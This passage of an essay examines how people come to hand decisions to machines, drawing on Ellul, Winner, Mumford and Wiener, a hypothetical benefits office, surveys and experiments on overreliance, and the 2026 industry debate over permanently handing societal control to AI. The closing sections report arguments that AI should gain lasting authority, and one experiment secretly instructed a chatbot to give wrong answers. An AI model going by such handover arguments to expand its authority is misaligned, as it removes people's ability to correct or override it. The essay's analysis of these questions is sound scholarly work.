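As Winner explains the argument, people stop discussing ends such as justice or happiness because they assume they already know what these involve. Meanwhile, they become very good at finding and comparing means, and that comparison takes over the discussion. They compare means mostly by efficiency, which leaves little to decide, and Ellul thought a machine could make the choice just as well.

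The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote the foreword to the English edition of Ellul's book, described a civilisation in pursuit of "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends" (quoted in Elwell (2026), *Technique and Control*, a sympathetic study of Ellul). In another passage, which Mars Hill Audio reprints, Merton adds that people come to value know-how in itself and to require that things they once prized for their own sake be useful for something else.

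Ellul's point about choices that make themselves is true when the options differ only in efficiency, as two pumps might. It is less convincing when they also differ in how they treat people, because efficiency then settles the choice only if someone decides to ignore that difference or fails to notice it.

### Reverse adaptation

Winner calls this change reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People take efficiency, speed and productivity, which are sensible standards for a factory, and apply them to parts of life where they would once have seemed out of place. One of his examples is the speed-reading course, which treats reading as a way to take in as much information per minute as possible. Nietzsche, by contrast, advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read.

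Winner describes two ways this happens. People who spend their working days meeting technical standards may start to judge everything else by them. Organisations also arrange decisions so that only technical considerations make a difference. For example, a manager may care about justice, but the form she fills in to buy software covers price and speed.

Measurement strengthens the effect, because a test measures only some qualities. In the 1970s, American high-school students spent much of their time preparing for multiple-choice college entrance examinations. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers warned that schools would not value writing if the examination did not require it.

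This example shows that a test can change what schools teach. The teachers who gave the warning evidently still cared about writing, and incentives may explain why they neglected it, since their students needed high scores. Winner's larger claim is that people's own values change, and supporting it would require evidence that they keep pursuing the score even when it has no consequences.

He does not claim that technology has become independent of what people want, and he accepts that people might, with heroic effort, keep technical standards out of the rest of their lives.

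### Adopting a technology without deciding to

People can also ignore an aim because nobody raises it when they adopt a technology. Winner calls this technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He used the word briefly in 1977, when he compared modern societies to delegates who had slept through the convention that wrote the US Constitution. He developed the idea in the essay *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983) and included a version of the essay in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986).

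According to Winner, people judge a new device on narrow grounds, such as whether it meets a need, is more efficient than the old one, makes a profit or is convenient. They discover its wider effects later and call them side effects. None of the engineers who perfected television and few of the families who bought early sets meant it to become a universal babysitter. Parents found one by one that it kept children quiet, and no one considered whether a whole society should entertain its children this way.

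In reverse adaptation, people gradually replace their original aim with something the machine does well. People who are sleepwalking may still hold their aim, but they never ask how the new device will affect it. Asking that question before the purchase would help them, but it would do less for people who have already come to think that faster is better.

### Mumford's bribe

*Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) asks why people submit so easily to large, centrally directed technical systems. The rulers of ancient Egypt had to force people to build pyramids, but Mumford argues that modern systems win people over by sharing what they produce. The offer, which he calls a "magnificent bribe", gives each person food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly get in the past.

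In return, people must ask only for what the system provides and accept everything it provides, in amounts that suit the system rather than the person. Real Life's *The Magnificent Bribe* uses Mumford's idea to explain why people now trade autonomy for convenience when dealing with technology companies.

Mumford considers the objection that this may be a fair bargain, since the goods are real and people have wanted them for thousands of years. He does not deny their value, but thinks people should count what they give up. He also warns, without predicting it, that they might lose the goods too, because a system that nobody effectively directs may poison people while feeding them.

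This reply gives people a reason to examine the bargain but does not show that it is a bad one. Someone who has gone hungry may understand the terms and still accept them. Mumford's stronger point is that people have to accept or refuse the whole offer. If they could have the food and keep a say in how the system runs, they would not need to trade one for the other.

He admired the astronaut John Glenn, who had to take over when his capsule's automatic controls malfunctioned in orbit in 1962. A passenger who had accepted a comfortable flight in a capsule without manual controls could not have taken over.

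In Mumford's account, people still know what they want and get much of it, while in Ellul's and Winner's accounts they stop thinking about what they wanted. Both explanations can be true at once, and Mumford himself writes that speed and automation have become ends in themselves. An organisation's managers might pursue speed out of habit while its customers accept the results because the service is cheap.

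### A machine to take the blame

People who run an automated system may also gain someone or something else to blame. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), describes "gadget worshipers", engineers and organisers who are impatient with human unpredictability. Such a person chooses meek subordinates and is delighted that a machine can do some of their work without talking back.

Wiener thinks many of them also want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by passing it to a device they do not fully understand but assume to be objective. He compares this to issuing some blank cartridges to a firing squad, so that each soldier can believe he did not fire a fatal shot. Wiener concedes that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case, because someone who hands a decision to a machine to escape blame can always say she did it for accuracy.

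An official who relies on an automated system gives up some control and gets protection from blame, which is closer to Mumford's bargain than to forgetting. The people affected by the system's decisions get no such protection, and they may find it harder to complain because everyone they speak to can blame the machine.

Wiener recommended leaving to people what people do well and to computers what computers do well. For translation, he suggested that a machine could offer several versions of each sentence and an expert could choose the one that best fits the meaning. He rejected the idea that machines would let people rest from thinking, because somebody still has to work out what to ask the machines for.

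Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. The money comes as a payment from their son's employer after the son dies in a factory accident. Wiener expected automated systems to be as literal as the charm. The danger is greatest when people learn what they asked for only at the end, like the owner in his bottle factory example.

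### A benefits office that closes cases faster

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month, all from people entitled to payment. Each claim takes an officer half an hour, and the office has too few officers, so people wait eight weeks for their money and some fall into debt. Head office therefore starts to judge the office's director on how many claims her staff close per hour. She buys a system that reads the forms and prepares decisions, and an officer can sign off each one in six minutes.

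The system cannot interpret 100 of the forms. Officers could phone those claimants and settle each case in half an hour. Or the system could refuse the claims and invite the claimants to apply again, with an officer signing each refusal in the usual six minutes. If it does, 60 apply again and get their money, while 40 give up. Each new application takes another six minutes and counts as another case.

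| Method | Staff hours | Cases closed | Closed per hour | Entitled people left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 500 | 1,000 | 2 | 0 |
| New system, officers telephone | 140 | 1,000 | 7.1 | 0 |
| New system, automatic refusal | 106 | 1,060 | 10 | 40 |

Both ways of using the system save enough time to end the eight-week wait. Automatic refusal saves a further 34 hours a month but leaves 40 people without money they are owed. It also produces the highest figure for cases closed per hour, partly because the office counts 60 people twice. Head office got the closed cases it asked for, but in a way that harmed those 40 people.

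Reverse adaptation might lead the office to automatic refusal as follows. In the first year, the director remembers that closed cases matter because people need their money. Her officers telephone claimants, and she reads a sample of refusals each month. Both tasks lower the number of cases closed per hour, so she cuts back on them when she needs to raise that figure. New officers learn the job from a screen that displays it. By the third year, staff praise one another for closing cases and no longer ask whether they treat claimants rightly, although nobody decided that this mattered less.

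Inattention could have the same result more quickly. The committee that buys the system asks whether it is reliable, affordable and faster than working by hand, and finds that it is all three. No one asks what will happen to a claimant whose circumstances do not fit the form, although every member would agree that she should get her money.

If Mumford is right, the people involved better understand what they are doing. Officers get a manageable workload, taxpayers get a cheaper office, and most claimants get their money within days. In return, claimants have to describe their lives in the form's categories and can no longer explain themselves to a person. Most of them would probably accept that to avoid waiting eight weeks.

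But the 40 people who go unpaid do not get the benefit that was supposed to make up for their loss. Mumford writes as if each person receives the goods and gives up the control, whereas here 900 people gain and a small group bears most of the loss. The office also offers claimants a choice only between automatic refusal and the old delays. If it told them about the telephone calls, few would see why 40 people should lose their payments to save 34 hours of work.

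### How to tell the explanations apart

A simpler explanation is that people want good results and are right to want them. Waiting eight weeks for rent money is a serious harm, and someone who is glad to get it in three days isn't overlooking anything. If officers telephone the 100 claimants, the new system matches or beats the old method on everything in the table that matters. Good performance is then an excellent reason to adopt it. Problems start only when the office measures something other than what people want.

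These explanations lead to different expectations about how the office's staff will behave.

| Why staff use automatic refusal | Before anyone complains | When they hear about the 40 people | If more speed would help nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lost sight of the aim | They have stopped checking refusals | They are surprised and start telephoning | They lose interest once reminded of the aim |
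| They value speed for itself | They have stopped checking refusals | They worry about the hourly figure | They still want more speed |
| They accepted a bargain | They know roughly who loses | They defend it as the price | They want the telephone calls back |
| They want good results and thought this gave them | They check refusals regularly | They correct the mistake | They stop pursuing speed |

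The last column gives the clearest test of reverse adaptation. Suppose the office has no backlog, every claimant gets her money the next morning, and a supplier offers software that decides cases in a tenth of the time but saves no money. A director who still wants the software values speed for its own sake, while one who turns it down probably wanted speed only for its results.

If the minutes of a meeting showed managers weighing 40 people going unpaid against 34 hours of work, that would be strong evidence against the explanations based on forgetting and sleepwalking. Mumford's account would be seriously weakened if nobody could say what they had given up, or if people stayed loyal to the system after its benefits had gone. If figures on wrong refusals cost nothing to collect and managers still would not look at them, it would be hard to believe that they only wanted good results.

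Two other causes can produce the same behaviour. Like the manager judged on one year's results, the director may know what is wrong and still chase the figure because her job depends on it. Head office could test this by judging her on correct payments instead. If her officers then began telephoning claimants again within a week, her aims had probably never changed. Staff may also keep a system they dislike because going back would cost too much, so their continued use of it proves little unless they could afford to give it up.

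Records from the time of the purchase are better evidence of people's reasons than later interviews. Someone who never thought about the 40 claimants may later explain that every system has drawbacks, which makes an oversight sound like a deliberate trade-off.

### Determinism and nostalgia

Critics have long accused Ellul of determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and people can do little about it. Elwell reviews several of them. In 1965, Howard Falk rejected the claim that technique had escaped human control, and Rupert Hall complained that Ellul predicted disaster, ignored the benefits of technology and had no faith in people's ability to respond. In a 2012 review, John Coleman took Ellul's analysis seriously but objected that people can withdraw their consent from a social order, as they do in revolutions.

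Ellul replied that he was describing how institutions behave, not denying that individuals have free will. He asked critics to check his facts before calling him a pessimist. Elwell thinks events since 1954 have largely supported Ellul, and points to larger organisations, more surveillance and more skilful propaganda.

These trends show that organisations have more techniques, but not that people have stopped asking what the techniques are for, which is the theory's more interesting claim. Elwell also makes the theory very hard to test. He grants that social movements can soften the effects of technology, but argues that they also spread technique, because they always propose more regulation, planning or education. Suppose the benefits office's claimants organised and won a yearly check on refusals. By this reasoning they would have added one more technique, even though 40 people a month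 might get their money as a result. Both obedience and successful resistance would then confirm the theory.

Winner himself criticises technological determinism. Its strong form, as he described it in 1977, is the view that a society's technology shapes everything else in it and that new technology is the most important source of social change. He thinks no one can prove this, because climate, religion, markets and politics also affect a society, including its technology. For example, Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy because his society had little use for it.

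In 1986 Winner adds that determinism does little justice to the real choices people face, so he prefers to speak of sleepwalking, from which people can wake. His earlier book is less consistent. There he says that technical standards need not spread through the rest of people's lives, but then that he can hardly see how they could fail to spread in the long run, which comes close to the determinism he rejects.

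In 1977 he suggested that the people who will live with a technology should help to design it, that non-experts should be able to understand it, and that it should be easy to change. He doubted that proposals like these would be enough to solve the problem. They would still be useful in the benefits office, because a claimant on the purchasing committee would probably ask what happens when the system cannot read a form.

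The charge of nostalgia fits Mumford best. He contrasts modern systems with "democratic technics", small-scale production by farmers and craftsmen who directed their own work. He claims that these workers kept some independence in the workshop and the farmyard even under oppressive rulers. He says little about how hard their lives were, although he notes that farming once took the labour of about 90% of the population. But he wants to keep the real advantages of modern technology, not return to that life, and he wants to cut the system back far enough for people to step in and choose differently.

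Winner complains that people call any critic of technology "antitechnology" to end the discussion, although nobody thinks a literary critic is against books. He is right that the label settles nothing, but critics invite it when they compare a new system with an idealised past. The old benefits office kept people waiting for eight weeks, and its officers may have been rude or unfair on the telephone. It would help claimants more to compare automatic refusal with a better use of the same software, which would take the office 34 hours a month.

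## Whether people really accept it without worry

In the United States, at least, surveys show a great deal of concern about AI. We would expect little if people were sleepwalking into dependence on it, as Winner's account suggests. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

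In 2021 only 37% were more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show that nearly all of the rise since then came between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The overall figure has barely moved since 2023, but among adults under 30 it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. They found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% a year earlier, and only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Some 40% expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% expected it to make them better. When people who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why in their own words, they most often mentioned the weakening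 of human skills and connections. Bainbridge had raised the same worry about skills in industrial plants.

### Worry and use in the same population

The same public uses AI a lot. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 about their habits and opinions.

| What US adults reported in February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 49% |
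| Use them every day | 24% |
| Use them for tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38% |
| Use them for medical advice | 20% |
| Read AI summaries above search results | 60% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Think AI is advancing too slowly | 2% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society over 20 years | 40% |
| Expect AI to be good for society over 20 years | 16% |

In 2024 only 33% had used a chatbot, though Pew worded that question a little differently. Use seems to have grown by about half in two years without making people more enthusiastic.

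Some of the people in these totals both worry about AI and are willing to use it. In the 2025 survey, 61% of adults wanted more control and 73% were willing to let AI help with everyday activities at least a little. Those shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of adults must have given both answers. Age differences also suggest an overlap. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

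So many people worry about AI in general but still rely on it themselves. These can be consistent, just as someone can dislike what cars have done to her city and still drive to work. People also judge AI's wider effects more harshly than its effects on themselves. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so about 60% of users see a benefit and about 10% see a harm.

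The worries are also mostly about things other than taking decisions back. Seventy-one percent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the same share expect it to make their personal information less secure. Someone who wants "more control" may want to turn off an unwanted feature on her phone, and may never have considered whether she could do her work if the software stopped. Her opinion about AI is also a poor guide to what she does when a confidently worded answer appears on her screen.

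### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They looked for cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool but keeps judging the result, such as by using a calculator for one step of a problem.

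Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation for each. These participants could consult the chatbot as much as they liked, ignore it, or reject its answers.

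In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted theirs on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 73.2% of the time.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
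|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 14 when it was wrong. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect when they did was larger. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average against 65% for people without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

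Using the chatbot was not foolish. If it gives the right answer with probability *r*, the first row of the table implies an average score of

71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*),

which is higher than 45.8 whenever *r* is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore still raised the average score slightly, to about 51%, assuming that people would use it the same way however reliable it was. The trouble is that confidence rose by 12 points while accuracy rose by only about 5, and that people could not tell the good answers from the bad ones.

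The 79.8% rate also overstates how often people gave up their own judgement. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people reach by themselves, so a participant who agreed with it may have made the mistake before consulting the chatbot. People probably also asked for help on the puzzles they found hardest. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because Shaw and Nave chose at random when the chatbot would be wrong.

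In the second experiment, 485 people had a chatbot for all but one of the puzzles, and some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On the puzzle without a chatbot, 32.6% of the hurried group answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of the others. Hurried people who used the chatbot regularly got 71.3% right when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. So a reliable assistant is most useful to someone short of time, who also has trouble catching its mistakes. But time pressure did not clearly make people more willing to follow the chatbot. They followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under pressure and 74.6% of the time without it.

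In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, but still accepted more than half of them. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than trusting the chatbot less overall. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

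People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong advice, so general wariness may offer some protection. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the puzzles took a few minutes, and a wrong answer cost a participant at most 20 cents, plus a chance in a lottery. People might check advice about a mortgage more carefully, or they might defer more because they find mortgages harder than puzzles.

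### Conversations that users rated highly

People do bring serious personal questions to chatbots. Sharma and colleagues looked at what happens when they do, using conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in only 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily.

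The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Actual distortion was rarer. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because a user who later regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

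The users were seldom passive. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative and what they should write, and they rarely argued with the reply. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's immediate preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that people may really want to defer. Ratings can't show which is true, because someone whose false belief a chatbot has just confirmed will probably be pleased with the chatbot. Most of the users who acted on such beliefs kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring is not harmful in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's advice may be doing what she thinks best, and so may a few chatbot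 users.

### When people refuse a machine's advice

Older research found algorithm aversion, the opposite of surrender. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) defines it as a tendency to distrust or reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm has proved better than human judgement. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

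People also seem to value the right to decide for its own sake. In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, a participant could keep the right to make a choice that affected her pay or give that right to another participant. Each option amounted to a gamble, and the researchers separately measured how much she valued each gamble when no right to decide came with it. Most participants gave up the right only if delegating offered them a better gamble than deciding for themselves, so they were in effect willing to accept a worse gamble to keep it. People might feel differently about handing a choice to a machine rather than a person.

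In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation". The effect was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

These findings are more compatible than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the algorithm's errors, while someone who receives a single piece of advice has no errors to react to. People also resist algorithms more when a task seems subjective or emotional, or when the stakes are high, according to the research reviewed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Kennedy and colleagues found a similar pattern in public opinion. In their results, 70% of adults would give AI at least a small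 role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but 73% would give it no role in advising people about their faith.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes close to testing aversion to a modern chatbot, since feedback after every puzzle exposed the chatbot's mistakes. People rejected its wrong answers twice as often but kept following its right ones, which is more sensible than avoiding it. Such feedback is rare in ordinary use. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner never finds out how the other choice would have turned out, so she may never see the error that would put her off using it.

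In a second paper, Dietvorst and his colleagues showed that people will overcome their aversion and use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* attributes this to a greater sense of control, because people feel that they can correct the model's mistakes. This helps designers who want people to use a good forecast, but it also means that a small amount of nominal control may be enough to satisfy someone who would otherwise object. The hypothetical hospital's override button, for example, might reassure the night coordinator even though she can hardly ever use it.

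### What experts fear and companies disclose

People who study AI's risks for a living might worry more about losing control than the public does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 of these experts, from 37 countries, between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

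The experts rated 24 risks, including "loss of human agency", which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems reducing human control. For every risk, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 5%, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. Five risks stayed above 10% with those precautions, including weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. Loss of human agency was not among them, so its average estimate was between 5% and 10%.

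These numbers are high for a five-year period, and there are reasons to discount them. Many of the experts volunteered, and each estimated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The scale also suits sudden disasters better than slow losses. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Some of them may have felt that counting deaths and dollars leaves out what is bad about overreliance.

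The largest companies rarely mention the subject. Early in 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 public documents for *Unmitigated?* from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They checked whether each company had acknowledged any of the same 24 risks.

| Risk acknowledged in public documents | Share of the 100 largest companies |
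|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| None of the 24 | 32% |

The four companies that acknowledged loss of human agency were all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. No bank, retailer or drug maker among the 100 mentioned it. Meanwhile, the share of US companies with at least 250 employees using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to census figures in the same study.

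Silence in an annual report is weak evidence about what managers think. A company may train its staff to work without AI and never tell investors, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. Of the 100 companies, 71 reported some precaution, but seldom in enough detail to match it to a particular risk. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Companies probably write most about risks that regulators and courts already ask about, such as discrimination. Some may report nothing because, like the accounting firm AccComp, they have not noticed that their staff have lost a skill.

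### Why worry does not stop people

One explanation for the gap is that people hand over decisions in steps too small to provoke a refusal. As developers gain experience, they approve more of what AI agents submit and supervise the agents less. This shows that delegation grows, but not that small steps are why people accept it. Testing that would require offering some people the whole delegation at once and others the same delegation in stages, which none of the studies described here did. The evidence from conversations is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs usually escalated during a conversation. But when users delegated actions, the most common pattern was to keep returning for help with one decision after another instead of handing over bigger ones.

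People may also accept automation because the benefits come immediately and the drawbacks come later. If an assistant saves a clerk 10 minutes today, she might need 15 minutes next year to relearn what she did not practise. If next year's minutes matter only half as much to her, they feel like 7.5 minutes, so she uses the assistant every time, even though she loses 5 minutes overall with each use. If her employer will pay for the relearning, she has no reason to hesitate.

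This explanation has the best support. Chatbot users mostly report immediate benefits and expect the harms to come years later. Users approved of conversations that could mislead them, and some who acted on such advice later regretted it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which was controlled, people rejected twice as many wrong answers when they immediately learned of each mistake and lost money because of it. This evidence is still indirect because the experiment did not compare early losses with late ones. It also concerned wrong answers, which are easier to notice than a skill that fades over several years.

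Responsibility may also be spread so widely that nobody acts. In the Delphi study, the experts judged AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues argue that when many parties share responsibility, none may take it, and that competition discourages developers from taking precautions alone. They did not measure either effect.

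The surveys count against the idea that people relax because they believe someone competent is in charge. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of the adults they questioned had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. But the surveys don't rule out that people distrust everyone involved and still go along because they think, correctly in most cases, that their own refusal would change nothing.

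Finally, people may go along with AI because they have no real choice. In a survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 57% of adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is part of their lives. Search engines put AI summaries at the top of the page unasked, and 10% of adults were not sure whether they had ever read one. In 2026 a German court rejected Google's defence that users already knew not to trust its AI answers blindly. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI*, the court found that nothing had warned readers that the answers might be unreliable.

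The 57% figure is direct evidence that people feel they lack control, but it does not show that they use AI for that reason. Half of American adults do not use chatbots, so refusing them is possible. Shaw and Nave's participants were free to ignore the chatbot but consulted it about half the time, and the people who asked Claude to judge their partners had sought it out. Lack of choice explains much more about decisions that other people delegate. A job applicant cannot make an employer read her application without software, and a benefits claimant cannot choose an office that works by hand. People who tell pollsters that they are worried and want more control may be thinking of those systems rather than the chatbots they chose to use.

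## Whether humanity should ever hand over control for good

Some people who build or study AI think humanity should one day deliberately give it authority. A permanent handover would give AI systems lasting authority over society's major decisions, with no dependable way to take it back. Unlike the unplanned loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it would be a choice, so people can argue about it beforehand. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies began arguing about it in public.

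### What the companies' leaders said

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 25, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. They said some employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that in many cases it should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

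Executives at rival companies had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant giving up all human control over the future.

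In a Harvard lecture in October, Altman's colleague Dean Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the direction of society. He said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting the views as his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. An employee of a large AI company similarly told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other option once superintelligence exists (Teslo, *Handing over humanity*, 2026).

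Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. He also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he thinks people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, so that they still understand important matters. Axios stood by its report.

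Mills based part of her account on Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. That fits his distinction, since braking a car is a task. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less easily, because it describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it as one possibility, and he has said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

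Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that it matches Amodei's other public statements, and that the closest thing to contrary evidence is a slide from a 2023 company presentation. A day later, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains more broadly that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people.

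Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would require developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and they propose "evolving" limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks that making the limits evolving amounts to having no limits.

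Despite their quarrel, Amodei and Altman take similar public positions. Both reject rule by AI, and both sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. Neither has publicly defended a permanent handover, so the best arguments for one have to come from other people.

### When refusing costs lives

According to Mills, Amodei and others reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars. If human drivers in a country kill 40,000 people a year and automated cars would kill 4,000, each year of refusal would mean 36,000 more deaths, and it is hard to justify those deaths to the victims' families by saying that other people enjoyed being in control of their cars.

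If AI drives more safely than people do, that is a strong argument for letting it drive. A legislature can allow automated cars this year for that reason and still keep the power to ban them later. To justify giving up that power for good, someone would have to show that keeping it causes deaths.

It might. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a frightening crash leads the government to ban automated cars for a year. Keeping the power to ban them then costs 3,600 lives a year on average, or 180,000 over 50 years. Now suppose there is also a probability *q* that after 25 years the software changes for the worse and begins to kill an extra 400,000 people a year. A government that could still ban the cars would do so at once. One that could not would see 10 million more deaths by the end of the 50 years. Keeping the power saves more lives if

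*q* × 10,000,000 > 180,000,

or whenever *q* is above 1.8%. A permanent handover would therefore save lives only if people could be more than 98% sure that the cars would stay safe for half a century. With more frequent bans or milder failures, they could afford to be less sure. In reality people would find some way to stop dangerous cars, but they might not be able to stop a system that also ran the courts and the police.

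### Handing over to an AI that can change its mind

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for a handover. It is a personal guest post by a pseudonymous blogger in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The blogger argues that AI could eventually be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent and much faster. Speed matters because rapid technological change may require difficult decisions faster than people can make them.

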